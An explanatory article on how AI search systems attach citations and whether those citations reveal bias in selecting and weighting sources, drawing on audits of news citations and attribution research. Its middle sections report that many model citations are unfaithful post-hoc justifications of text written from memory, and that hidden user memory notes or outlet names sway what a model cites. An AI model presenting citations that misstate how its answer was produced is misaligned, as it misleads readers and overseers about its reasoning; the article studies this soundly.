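# Can source attribution reveal bias in how an AI model selects and weighs evidence?

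## How an AI system produces an answer with citations

An AI search system is a language model that searches the web, reads pages and writes an answer with citations. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions in ordinary words. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all offer AI search, and Google adds similar answers, called AI Overviews, to its search results. The citations are usually links that follow a sentence or appear in a list beside the text. They are the most common form of source attribution, which means any statement of the sources that an answer, or part of it, is based on.

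One good link is enough to support an answer about the boiling point of water. But no single page settles a contested question, one on which informed people or credible sources disagree, such as whether schools should ban smartphones. Any answer has to choose among pages and give some of them more room than others. A reader who sees a row of respectable links may conclude that the choice was fair, or at least that it can be checked. Whether that conclusion is safe depends on how the links got into the answer.

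### From the question to the pages

The model first decides whether to search. Its trained-in knowledge is what it can state from training alone, and it will have plenty on a subject as widely argued over as phones in schools. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who use its Claude models, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it can draw on stable knowledge, such as established facts or mathematics. The smartphone question falls somewhere between the two, since the arguments are old but some of the studies and laws are new.

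Models differ widely in how often they search before answering. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, put 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia to ten models. Gemini 3 Flash searched on 13.5% of them and DeepSeek V3.2 on 99.8%. Every question had a right answer on an official page, so the rates for contested questions may well differ. Models also skip searches in ordinary use. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave to real users in March and April 2025, and 15.6% of the answers involved no page visit in the logs. Even when a model does search, it uses its trained-in knowledge to word the queries and can draw on that knowledge for every sentence of the answer.

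The system next turns the question into search queries, often several. In a guide for website owners, Google calls this "query fan-out" and gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model may search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. For the smartphone question, a model might try "phone ban exam results", "phones classroom distraction study" and "school phone ban criticism". Omitting the last query may bias the answer before the system has retrieved any pages.

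Models given the same question search for different things. In the 18 days before the November 2026 elections in the United States, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and concentrated on positions. Neither habit is partisan on its face, but voters learn different things from polls than from candidates' positions. A model may also run several searches for one answer. Anthropic puts the usual number at one to three for a single fact and at ten or more for comparative research. OpenAI's *Web search*, the equivalent documentation for GPT models, describes models that refine their searches as they read the results, so a page that happens to come up early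 can influence later queries.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the retrieval step finds documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Google's AI features take their pages from the company's core ranking systems, so a page that ranks badly in ordinary search is also at a disadvantage in these features. Companies that build products on AI search tools can also change which pages are retrieved, through settings that citations don't record. OpenAI's tool lets them restrict results to as many as 100 domains, or block as many, and Anthropic's can adjust results to the user's country or city.

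The model then reads some or all of what the search found. OpenAI's logs record running a search, opening a page and looking for something within a page as separate actions, and developers can set how much material from the results reaches the model. Recent versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write and run code that filters the results before they enter its context window, the text available to the model as it writes. Filtering is meant to save computation by dropping irrelevant material, but deciding what is relevant requires judgement. A filter that keeps only passages about exam results will discard the paragraph about the pupil who monitors diabetes with a phone.

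### Three ways of attaching a citation

A citation is a record that ties a link to specific words in an answer. In an example from Google's developer documentation, Gemini is asked who won the Euro 2024 football tournament and answers in two sentences. The first is linked to Al Jazeera and the second to UEFA. Anthropic's citations also include up to 150 characters of text from the cited page. A citation does not record how the system matched the link to the words. Systems do this matching in three ways.

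One way is for the model to write an answer without attributions and for a separate step to find evidence for it afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this generate-then-retrieve. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) gives an early example, RARR, which searched for support for any model's text and then edited whatever it could not support, keeping the rest as close to the original as it could. Asked about smartphone bans, the model would first write that they raise test scores, and the system would then look for a page to cite. A search for support is unlikely to turn up pages that find no effect.

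Citations can also come from a second search. The model reads a set of retrieved pages and writes its answer without citations, then a second, independent search finds pages to attach. Google's *AI features and your website*, an earlier version of its advice to site owners, described a similar process in which the company's models "identify more supporting web pages" while generating a response, to show a wider set of links. The wording doesn't make clear whether the model also uses those extra pages to write the answer. If it doesn't, a reader who clicks a link may land on a page that played no part in the writing.

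The remaining way is for the model to cite sources as it writes. Often an instruction is enough to make it do this. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of how a page's presentation affects its chance of being cited, imitated a commercial product by telling the model to use only the supplied pages and to "Cite every factual sentence with source IDs". Such an instruction requires the model to cite a source even for a factual sentence that came from its training.

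Real systems mix these procedures. Command R+, which Cohere trained to give cited answers, first predicts which documents are relevant and which of those it should cite. It then drafts an answer without citations, followed by a version with them. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* described Anthropic's Research feature when it ran on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. A lead agent sent several sub-agents to search in parallel. Once it had enough material, according to Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, a separate citation agent went through the report and the collected documents to find where citations belonged. The system thus added citations after writing the report, but drew them from pages it already had. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, found that among published research methods that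 rely on outside documents, 58% retrieve before writing and 18% afterwards, though the split may be quite different for commercial products.

The order in which a system writes and cites matters because a citation can be correct without being faithful. A citation is correct if the source supports the sentence that cites it, and faithful if the source also helped cause that sentence. Wallat and colleagues hold that citations a system adds after writing the answer, or through a second search, are unfaithful by design because they don't reflect how the system produced the answer. They hold that citations made during writing may be faithful, but aren't guaranteed to be.

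That seems right when the system searches for new pages to cite for a finished text. It is a little too strong when a citation agent works from pages the system actually used, since the agent may well find the page that influenced the text. *C²-Cite* (2026) also describes methods that work on a finished answer by examining the model's internal signals, such as attention patterns. These signals show roughly which parts of the input the model drew on at each point. Such methods are at least meant to identify what caused a sentence, so we cannot tell whether a citation is faithful just from when it was added.

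The number of links is an even worse guide. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares citing while writing with citing afterwards, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even then. On FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but supplied only 27% of the citations listed as correct in the collection. Citing afterwards scored 75% and supplied 74%. The two methods performed almost equally on a set of scientific papers, so the trade-off is not universal. Where it does hold, the method that supplies more links connects sentences less reliably to the pages they cite.

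### Selection and weighting

Bias in a cited answer can take two forms, selection and weighting. Selection is which sources a system searches for, reads and cites, and which it leaves out. Weighting is how much each source the model read affects the answer. For example, a system might read ten pages from each side of the smartphone debate but present only the case for a ban, which would be a failure of weighting. If it instead read only pages in favour of a ban and reported them accurately, qualifications included, the bias would lie entirely in selection, and checking each sentence against its source would find no errors.

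Selection goes on after the search has finished, because the model still has to pick which pages to cite. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, isolated this step by giving six models fixed search results for questions about the 2026 midterm elections, so that nothing in the search itself could vary. Hagar then changed what the system remembered about its user. A stored note that the user preferred a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three cited sources. Someone looking at those links would see the publisher and have no sign of the note. (The user might at least recognise a familiar taste.)

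An answer can also cite fewer pages than the system consulted. In the 2025 logs that Strauss and colleagues studied, the median answer from Perplexity's Sonar models had ten pages in its search log and five citations. OpenAI says its inline citations show only the most relevant references, and the complete list of pages consulted, which developers can request, is often longer. A list of sources may also include pages that contributed nothing to the answer. According to xAI, the company that makes Grok, when a developer turns off inline citations, Grok still lists the sources it encountered during the search but doesn't connect them to particular sentences.

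Weighting is harder to see than selection, because a page can influence an answer without being the source of any particular sentence. It may affect the order of the arguments or how confidently the opening line is worded.

### An invented example

Suppose the web has 40 pages on banning smartphones in schools, 20 in favour and 20 against. The system searches, reads, cites and writes as follows.

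| Step | For a ban | Against | Share in favour | Can the reader see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant pages that exist | 20 | 20 | 50% | No |
| Pages the search returns | 7 | 3 | 70% | No |
| Pages the model reads | 5 | 1 | 83% | No |
| Pages the answer cites | 3 | 1 | 75% | Yes |
| Sentences in the answer | 4 | 1 | 80% | Yes |

The reader sees only the last two figures. The citation list is 75% favourable, so it looks more balanced than the pages the model read, which were 83% favourable. The number of opposing pages stayed the same, and the share fell because the answer left two favourable pages uncited. Those two pages may still have shaped the four favourable sentences.

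A little arithmetic separates what each step did. The search returned 7 of the 20 favourable pages (35%) and 3 of the 20 opposing ones (15%), so a favourable page was 2.33 times as likely to come back. The model then read 5 of the 7 favourable results and 1 of the 3 opposing ones, which favours a ban by a further factor of 2.14. Citing worked the other way: 3 of 5 favourable pages got a link and so did the only opposing page, a factor of 0.6. Finally the answer has four sentences for three favourable citations and one sentence for one opposing citation, a factor of 1.33. Multiplied together, the four factors give 4, which is the four-to-one ratio of the finished text. From the answer alone a reader can calculate only the 1.33. The two largest factors belong to the search and the reading, and both are out of sight. (Counting sentences is in any case a crude measure of weight. One sentence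 noting that the favourable studies are badly designed could outweigh the other four.)

The model could have produced the same five sentences and four links in very different ways. If 30 of the 40 pages had favoured a ban and 10 had opposed it, the three-to-one split in the links would match the pages exactly. The model might instead have read three pages from each side and cited all three in favour but only one against. Or it might have written all five sentences from trained-in knowledge, without reading anything, and then found four pages that supported them.

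Researchers can see more of this process than readers can, though seldom all of it. Hagar's software records everything the model is given at each step. Liu and colleagues had search logs and a known official page for every question, and could attribute 72.1% of the wrong answers to problems with retrieval. A contested question has no such page to check against. Strauss and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trimmed the logs they worked from, partly because 7% of GPT-4o's citations did not appear in them. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries and chose to study only the citations that users see, while noting that the systems may process other pages first. Most readers also see only the answer and its citations, and they have one answer instead of thousands. Which of these can they infer from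 the links and sentences alone: what the model searched for, what the search returned, what the model read, what it cited, or how much each page influenced the answer?

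## Four views of what citations can show

Researchers disagree about what citations are for, and what a reader can infer from them depends partly on the answer. Some see citations as a way to check an answer claim by claim. Others collect them by the thousand to find out which outlets a system favours. A third group regards a citation as just more text from the model, which may or may not reflect what the model used. Some legal and journalism scholars dispute that a fair system would treat its sources equally.

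### Citations make an answer checkable

A language model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones, and few readers can judge how reliable a model is. If the model links every claim to a page, they can read the page and decide whether to trust it, so they don't have to trust the model.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A sentence *s* is attributable to *P*, the passages that the system offers as its source, if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*". The answer can depend on when the sentence is interpreted. For example, "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and is true now.

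The test also takes context into account. In the paper's main example, a user asks about Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that sentence alone, because "he" could be anyone, so the test applies to a full paraphrase, which says that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release, November 1968. It doesn't give his age, but the sentence passes because a reader can work it out. Rashkin and colleagues accept that people will disagree about how much inference to allow.

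Human raters apply the standard in two stages. They first see the reply without its source and decide whether they understand it. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to withhold the source at first, since raters who can see it may use it to fill gaps in the reply. The raters then read the source and decide whether it supports everything in the reply. A reply fails if it contains even one unsupported phrase, uses misleading wording or leaves out important context. For example, if a page reports that phone bans helped only the weaker pupils, a reply that cites it for "phone bans raise exam results" fails. But raters consider only the context in the cited page, so a study that found no effect doesn't change the result if the system never cited it.

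In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) applied the standard to whole answers from AI search systems, using two measures. **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their citations fully support. **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Every statement about the world counts towards recall, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. An answer that cited the entire web after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision. If an answer had ten sentences and only one citation, which fully supported its sentence, precision would be perfect but recall would be 10%.

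Sentences with several links need an extra rule. A link that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's links together support all of it and none of them does so alone. Write *F* for the number of links that give full support, *H* for the number of partial ones that count under this rule, and *N* for all the links in the answer. Then:

precision = (*F* + *H*) / *N*

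The invented answer on smartphone bans has five sentences and cites pages A, B and C, which favour a ban, and page D, which opposes one.

| Sentence | Links | What the pages support | Full support? | Links that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam results rose after bans, most of all for weaker pupils. | A, B | A: the rise. B: the larger gain for weaker pupils | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Pupils pay more attention in class. | B | All of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
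| Almost all teachers support bans. | C | Only that most teachers do | No | 0 of 1 |
| Bans cost schools very little. | None | Nothing | No | None |
| Critics worry that parents can't reach their children in an emergency. | D, A | D: all of it. A: nothing | Yes | 1 of 2 |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%. Two of the six links give full support and two more give partial support that counts, so precision is 4/6, or 67%. Liu, Zhang and Liang also combine recall and precision into a single score, their harmonic mean, which here is 63%.

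The system could raise both scores to 100% by changing "almost all" to "most", finding a page on costs and dropping the stray link to page A. The answer would still have four sentences for a ban and one against. An answer with those proportions reversed could also score 100%.

Liu, Zhang and Liang write that verifiability is not factuality, and that its purpose is to let readers draw their own conclusions. In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) deliberately make the same choice. They argue that attribution lets a user judge how trustworthy and nuanced a source is, without anyone having to rule on whether the claim is true. They add that a question may have many attributable answers, partly because opinions differ. This approach is attractive on contested questions, where people rarely agree on who should decide what is true. On this view, attribution makes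 answers checkable, but a claim that they are neutral needs separate evidence.

Early systems did not reliably make their answers even checkable. In February and March 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang collected answers to 1,450 queries from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Average citation recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. These fell to 44.3% and 67.8% on essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford, which are among the closest in the set to contested questions. YouChat had the least precise citations and the highest ratings for usefulness, while Bing Chat had the most precise citations and the lowest ratings. With only four systems, that could be a coincidence, but it illustrates why people who hold this view want links, since an answer can seem helpful whether or not anything supports it.

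Someone also has to check the citations. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* says this is a significant responsibility for users. The raters in the 2023 study needed about four minutes for each answer with citations and earned a dollar for it. Nelson Liu said in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) that he almost never checks Wikipedia's sources and just trusts it, though he called a source for every statement the "bare minimum" for trusting an AI system. These positions may be consistent, because thousands of people read a Wikipedia article and a few of them will follow the footnotes, while an AI system writes most of its answers for one person.

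### Citations are data about a system

One answer can't show what a system usually does. The invented answer cites three pages for a ban and one against. A system that chose a side for each page by tossing a fair coin would produce a split at least that favourable 5 times in 16, or 31% of the time. If 400 citations from many answers split 300 to 100, luck would be out of the question. (This treats every citation as independent. Those in one answer come from the same few searches, so in practice it takes more of them to rule out luck.)

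Researchers studied computer rankings this way long before AI search. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) begins with SABRE, an American Airlines system that travel agents used to book flights on most airlines. Employees noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they chose display criteria that favoured American's own flights. They called this "screen science". The company's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that American had built the system to give its own flights preferential display. In 1984 regulators ordered operators of reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

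Sandvig and colleagues propose testing internet platforms from outside. Their model is the audit study, which US government economists developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a well-known version, researchers send employers equivalent CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha. An employer may turn down one applicant for many reasons, but a consistent gap in responses between the names is evidence of discrimination. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) define an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and possible effects.

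An audit of citations needs a way to turn each link into a number. In *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) gave each website a leaning score based on the relative proportions of registered Republicans and Democrats who had linked to it on Twitter. They left out sites with fewer than 50 shares. They collected Google results from the browsers of 187 volunteers after Donald Trump's first inauguration. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so an average that gave more weight to results near the top came out to the right of a plain average of the same links. Anyone who scores a list of citations also has to decide whether to weight links by position, because readers may well notice the first link more than the ninth.

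Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, extended the method to AI search, using 366,087 citations from real conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations led to news outlets. Yang scored nearly all of these from −1, for outlets that mostly Democrats share, to +1, for outlets that mostly Republicans share, and counted anything beyond 0.33 in either direction as leaning. The news citations leaned left overall. Zhang and colleagues scored results on a different scale, which came from the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check and ran from −10 to +10, and those results also leaned left overall.

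A large collection of answers can also reveal that a system never cites a major source, which a single answer cannot show. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined 287 answers from an Icelandic system that searched the web. The news outlets it cited had audiences somewhat to the right of the population, and it never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

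Yang argues for counting citations because AI search systems act as gatekeepers for news. Media scholars first used that term for editors who decide what gets into the paper. A system that sends readers to some outlets and not others affects both the readers and the outlets. On this argument, a pattern in the citations matters even if they are a poor guide to how the system wrote its answers.

The auditors acknowledge a weakness in their numbers. The Icelandic auditors point out that a leaning score based on an outlet's audience doesn't measure the slant of the article the system cited. A newspaper with mostly left-wing readers can publish the best available case for a conservative policy.

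### Citations are part of the output

When a model cites as it writes, it generates the citations the same way it generates the words around them. Wallat and colleagues therefore class these citations as self-explanations, meaning accounts a model gives of its own answer. The reasoning a model writes out before answering is also a self-explanation, and earlier experiments had found that it doesn't always match how the model reached its conclusion. Wallat and colleagues expected citations to have the same problem.

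Wallat and colleagues keep the checkability standard. On their definition, a faithful citation must still be correct, and the cited document must be among those the system retrieved. They use a hypothetical example to show why correctness isn't enough. A model has to name the capital of Germany and has a document that gives the answer as Berlin. The model might take the answer from the document, or it might produce the answer from its training and then look for a document that supports it. In both cases the user sees "Berlin" and the same correct link.

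The same reasoning can be used against the auditors. Suppose two systems give identical answers, with identical links, to every question anyone asks. One weighs the pages it retrieves, while the other writes from trained-in knowledge and then finds pages to match. Both will have the same recall, precision and average leaning score, even over a million citations, because these are all calculated from the same output.

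Changing what the systems read would help. A researcher could rewrite page A so that exam results fall after a ban, or remove page D, the only one against. The first system's answer should change, but the second's should not. Wallat and colleagues set out two checks of this kind. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its statement or base it on something else. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. Failing either check is evidence against a citation, but passing both doesn't prove that it is faithful, because some unfaithful citations may also pass.

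Experiments so far suggest that the worry is realistic. In 2024, Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of Command R+'s citations were unfaithful in one of their tests. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

Changing the inputs can also reveal how much weight a model gives a source, which a list of links does not show. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed models pairs of articles with the same meaning under the names of different outlets and asked which was better. Several models strongly favoured certain outlets, which should not happen if they judged content alone. This source swap has the same design as the experiment with CVs from Emily and Lakisha. The audit tradition includes experiments as well as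 counts, and the objection from identical outputs applies only to the counts.

Some researchers doubt that even experiments on inputs go far enough. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) distinguish whether a source could support a claim from whether it caused the claim. (Heuss also co-authored the paper with Wallat.) They argue that finding the cause requires looking inside the model, because a model can produce the same text from a document or from memory. If a researcher deletes page D and the model still writes the sentence about emergencies, the model may never have used the page, or it may have used the page while it was there and relied on memory once it was gone.

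Van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that is open to researchers, and found that whether it cited a document depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the question and the document. They worked mainly with short factual questions, so the finding may not hold for long answers from larger models. People outside the companies can't examine most commercial systems this way, so they can only experiment with inputs.

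### Unequal treatment need not be bias

If an audit or experiment establishes that a system favours some sources, many people would call that bias, but others would say it is what the system is supposed to do.

The legal scholar Eric Goldman took the second position in a debate over ordinary search engines. In *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism*, he writes that search engines control what their users experience, as media companies do, although people assume they are neutral because they are automatic. He considers the resulting bias a beneficial consequence of optimising content for users, and argues that legislators should not treat it as a defect to correct.

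A few years later, some of Google's competitors and critics were calling for "search neutrality", which *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (The Laboratorium, 2011) describes as the idea that the law should require search engines to treat the websites they rank even-handedly. Grimmelmann replied there that some versions of the idea are too vague to measure and others measure the wrong thing. He argued that a search engine has to guess what a particular person wants, and people want very different things, so an outside standard of right and wrong results would replace their preferences with somebody else's. Search engines also help people avoid websites they don't want to see, and Grimmelmann expected neutrality rules to make results "spammier, more confusing, and less diverse". He also wrote that systematically favouring some kinds of content "isn't a defect for a search engine–it's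 the point", according to a summary on the blog The Technium.

The invented example has 20 pages for a smartphone ban and 20 against. Suppose ten of the pages against it are copies of one phone maker's press release. A system that divided its links equally between the two sides, and picked at random within each, would give a quarter of them to that press release. Hardly anyone would want this, and a system could avoid it only by treating pages unequally.

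Research on newspapers supports the same conclusion with a different argument. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) analysed how four leading US newspapers, including the *New York Times*, covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They concluded that the coverage had helped public discussion drift away from the science, partly because journalists followed the norm of balance. Maxwell Boykoff said in comments on ScienceBlog that by giving equal time to opposing views, the papers "significantly downplayed scientific understanding of the role humans play in global warming".

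In a 2011 article from the University of Colorado, Boykoff argues that pairing an expert who holds the mainstream view with a non-expert from the fringe makes a nearly universal finding look doubtful, and calls this "faux balance". The example is a 2009 CNN segment, "Climate Change Battle", whose host introduced "two of the best experts on climate change", one of whom was John Coleman, a founder of the Weather Channel. An AI system that gave each side the same number of links could leave the same impression, even if every link were correct.

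These two arguments can conflict because Goldman and Grimmelmann start from what users want, while Boykoff and Boykoff start from what the evidence supports. Under the first approach, pages that oppose a phone ban may best serve a parent who is looking for reasons to oppose it. Under the second, the parent should also learn how strong the opposing evidence is. The only conclusion the two approaches share is that an equal split isn't automatically fair.

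Some evidence suggests that models' preferences roughly follow reliability. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models pairs of conflicting, equally plausible facts about fictional people and things, and varied the kind of source behind each. Most of the models preferred government sources to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. Khan and colleagues found preferences that suited the subject. Models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but only 19% for papers on computer vision.

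A defence based on reliability doesn't cover everything these models did. Schuster and colleagues could reverse the models' preferences by repeating a claim from a less credible source, and repetition doesn't make a claim more reliable. The defence also fails if "reliable" just means whatever the system already favours. Someone has to establish a source's reliability separately, for example from a record of how often it has been right, before reliability can justify extra weight.

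The dispute affects auditors because every measurement of a lean needs a baseline. *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* (2022) criticises an earlier method that used the combined results of several search engines as the norm, since the engines might all lean the same way. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), an audit of results before elections, compared them with both an even distribution and outside benchmarks such as polls. The choice of baseline can change the finding. If one party has 60% support in the polls and gets 60% of the mentions, a system is biased by the first standard and neutral by the second. Neither standard accounts for which sources are accurate.

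### Where the views part

Several of these disagreements are about facts, which experiments can help settle, and the others are about what a fair answer would be.

| Question | Kind | What turns on it |
|---|---|---|
| Which sources does a system search for, read and cite? | Factual | Auditors infer a system's habits from its links, which may not match what it searched for or read. |
| Does the answer represent its cited sources fairly? | Mostly factual | Links make an answer checkable only if the pages support it. Raters still have to judge which missing context was important. |
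| Did the cited source help to produce the sentence? | Factual | A reader who only wants to verify a claim doesn't need to know. Anyone who treats citations as a record of how the system worked does. |
| Does a source's name change the weight of the same text? | Factual, then evaluative | A source swap can show that it does. Whether it should depends on how much the name indicates about reliability. |
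| Can anyone measure how far each source moved the answer? | Factual | If removing sources gives a good measure, outsiders can study weighting. If not, they may need access to the model's internals. |
| What mix of sources would be fair? | Evaluative | Candidates include an equal split, the balance of public opinion, the reliability of the sources and the wishes of the user. |
| Do readers check citations, and do they notice a lean? | Factual | Checkability protects readers only if somebody checks, and checking one claim at a time may not reveal what is missing. |

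## Which sources are searched for, read and cited

Auditors who want to know which sources an AI search system favours usually have to rely on its citations, because companies publish little else. With thousands of answers, they can say fairly confidently which sources the system sends readers to. It is less clear whether they can also tell what it searched for and read. A few recent studies recorded enough of the searching and reading to test this.

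### How auditors count citations

Yang's audit from spring 2025 illustrates the method with data from 24,069 conversations on a website where people put a question to two AI search systems at once and pick the better answer. Yang reduced each link to its domain, such as nytimes.com, which left 83,533 domains. Yang then used a list compiled from media-rating organisations and earlier research to identify 1,795 of them as news outlets. These outlets made up 2% of the domains but received about 9% of the citations.

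Outlets then get scores for political leaning and quality. The leaning score is based on links shared by more than 1.5 million Twitter users whom researchers had matched to American voter registrations. The quality score combines ratings from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and other assessors on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 separating low from high quality. Only 81% of the news citations went to an outlet with a quality score.

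To measure concentration, Yang used the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 when every outlet receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one outlet receives nearly all of them. Write *U* for the number of outlets a system cites at least once and *m* for the average number of citations per outlet. Take the difference between the counts of each pair of outlets, add these up, double the total and call it *D*. Then:

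*G* = *D* / (2 × *U*² × *m*)

Suppose a system cites four newspapers 6, 2, 1 and 1 times. The six pairs of newspapers differ by 4, 5, 5, 1, 1 and 0 citations, which add up to 16. *D* counts each pair twice, so it is 32. The average is 2.5 citations per newspaper, so the denominator is 2 × 4² × 2.5 = 80 and the index is 32/80 = 0.4.

The index measures how unevenly a system's citations are spread among the outlets it cites, but not how many outlets there are. A system that cited two newspapers five times each, and no other outlets, would score 0. If it then occasionally cited a third newspaper, its score would rise, even though its readers were getting more variety.

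Two systems that choose sources in the same way will still cite different outlets if people ask one mostly about football and the other mostly about elections. Yang therefore ran a regression on the 9,098 answers to English questions that cited at least one news outlet. A regression estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed, and this one adjusted for the topic, purpose and wording of the question, the user's country and the length of the answer, among other things. The differences between providers remained, and so did the lean to the left, with a baseline of 18.5% of news citations going to left-leaning outlets and 2.5% to right-leaning ones.

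### Concentrated compared with what?

News citations were heavily concentrated at all three of the providers that Yang studied.

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different news outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share of news citations to the 20 most cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
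| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality outlets (of those with a score) | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press received 12.2%. Perplexity has a higher Gini index than Google even though its top 20 outlets received a smaller share of its citations. This is because Perplexity cited many more outlets, a lot of them only once or twice, which raises the index.

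Zhang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They ran queries, most of them based on trending searches from July and August 2025, on six AI search systems and on ordinary Google and Bing. All six AI systems had a lower Gini index than either search engine, which means their citations were spread more evenly.

The two findings are compatible. Yang did not compare AI search with ordinary search, and AI citations can be very unequal but still less unequal than Google's results. Yang also counted only news outlets, while Zhang and colleagues counted every kind of website, from shops to encyclopedias.

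The number of citations also affects the index, because a system that makes few citations has little chance to cite the same site twice. A system that had cited only four pages, each from a different site, would score 0 even if it tended to favor certain sites. The AI systems gave an average of 4.3 links per answer, compared with 10.3 on the first page of an ordinary search. Grok 3 cited no website in 82% of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cited none in 38%.

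Zhang and colleagues found statistically reliable differences from the search engines for only three systems. Gemini and Grok scored lower than both Google and Bing, and ChatGPT scored lower than Google but not reliably lower than Bing. These three also had the fewest cited sources, from about 62,000 for Grok to 207,000 for ChatGPT. Copilot had more than a million, and its index was statistically indistinguishable from Google's and Bing's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that low counts explain part of the result for Gemini and Grok, and they may also do so for ChatGPT. The safest conclusion is that AI search in mid-2025 was roughly as concentrated as ordinary search, but gave each reader fewer than half as many links.

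The two kinds of search also linked to different websites. Only 38% of the websites in the study appeared in both, and 37% appeared only in AI answers.

AI citations can also be compared with what people read when they choose for themselves. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compares AI citations of news outlets in 76 countries with the number of visits those outlets receive. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition regulators use to assess mergers. The index adds up the squares of the outlets' shares, so it rises when there are few outlets. The system that divides its citations equally between two newspapers scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the one with the 6, 2, 1, 1 split scores 0.42. The Gini index ranks these two systems in the opposite order.

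By this measure, citations were more concentrated than visits for all five AI systems in the main comparison. In the median country, the ratio ranged from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini. Carragher accepts that some of this concentration may be unavoidable, since AI systems cite few sources in each answer. But the small number of citations can't explain which outlets the systems cited. The most cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of the 76 countries, and the systems' rankings of outlets were more similar to one another than to the rankings by visits.

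### Where the lean comes from

How far a mix of sources leans left depends on the scale used to rate them. Most of the news citations in Yang's data went to outlets rated as centre, but that category covers any score within 0.33 of zero, so it includes CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. A narrower range might put some of them in the left category.

The scale also rates foreign outlets by their American audience. *El País*, *Le Monde* and the Russian business site RBC count as left-leaning because of the Americans who shared them on Twitter, which is weak evidence of where they stand politically in Spain, France or Russia. These three make up 3.9 of the 14.5 percentage points of left-leaning citations from OpenAI's models.

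The two large audits provide little evidence about contested questions. Most questions in Yang's data were about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment. Zhang and colleagues included 2,281 questions from a set chosen for being controversial, but these were only 4% of their queries. The rest were trending keywords and the related questions that Google suggests.

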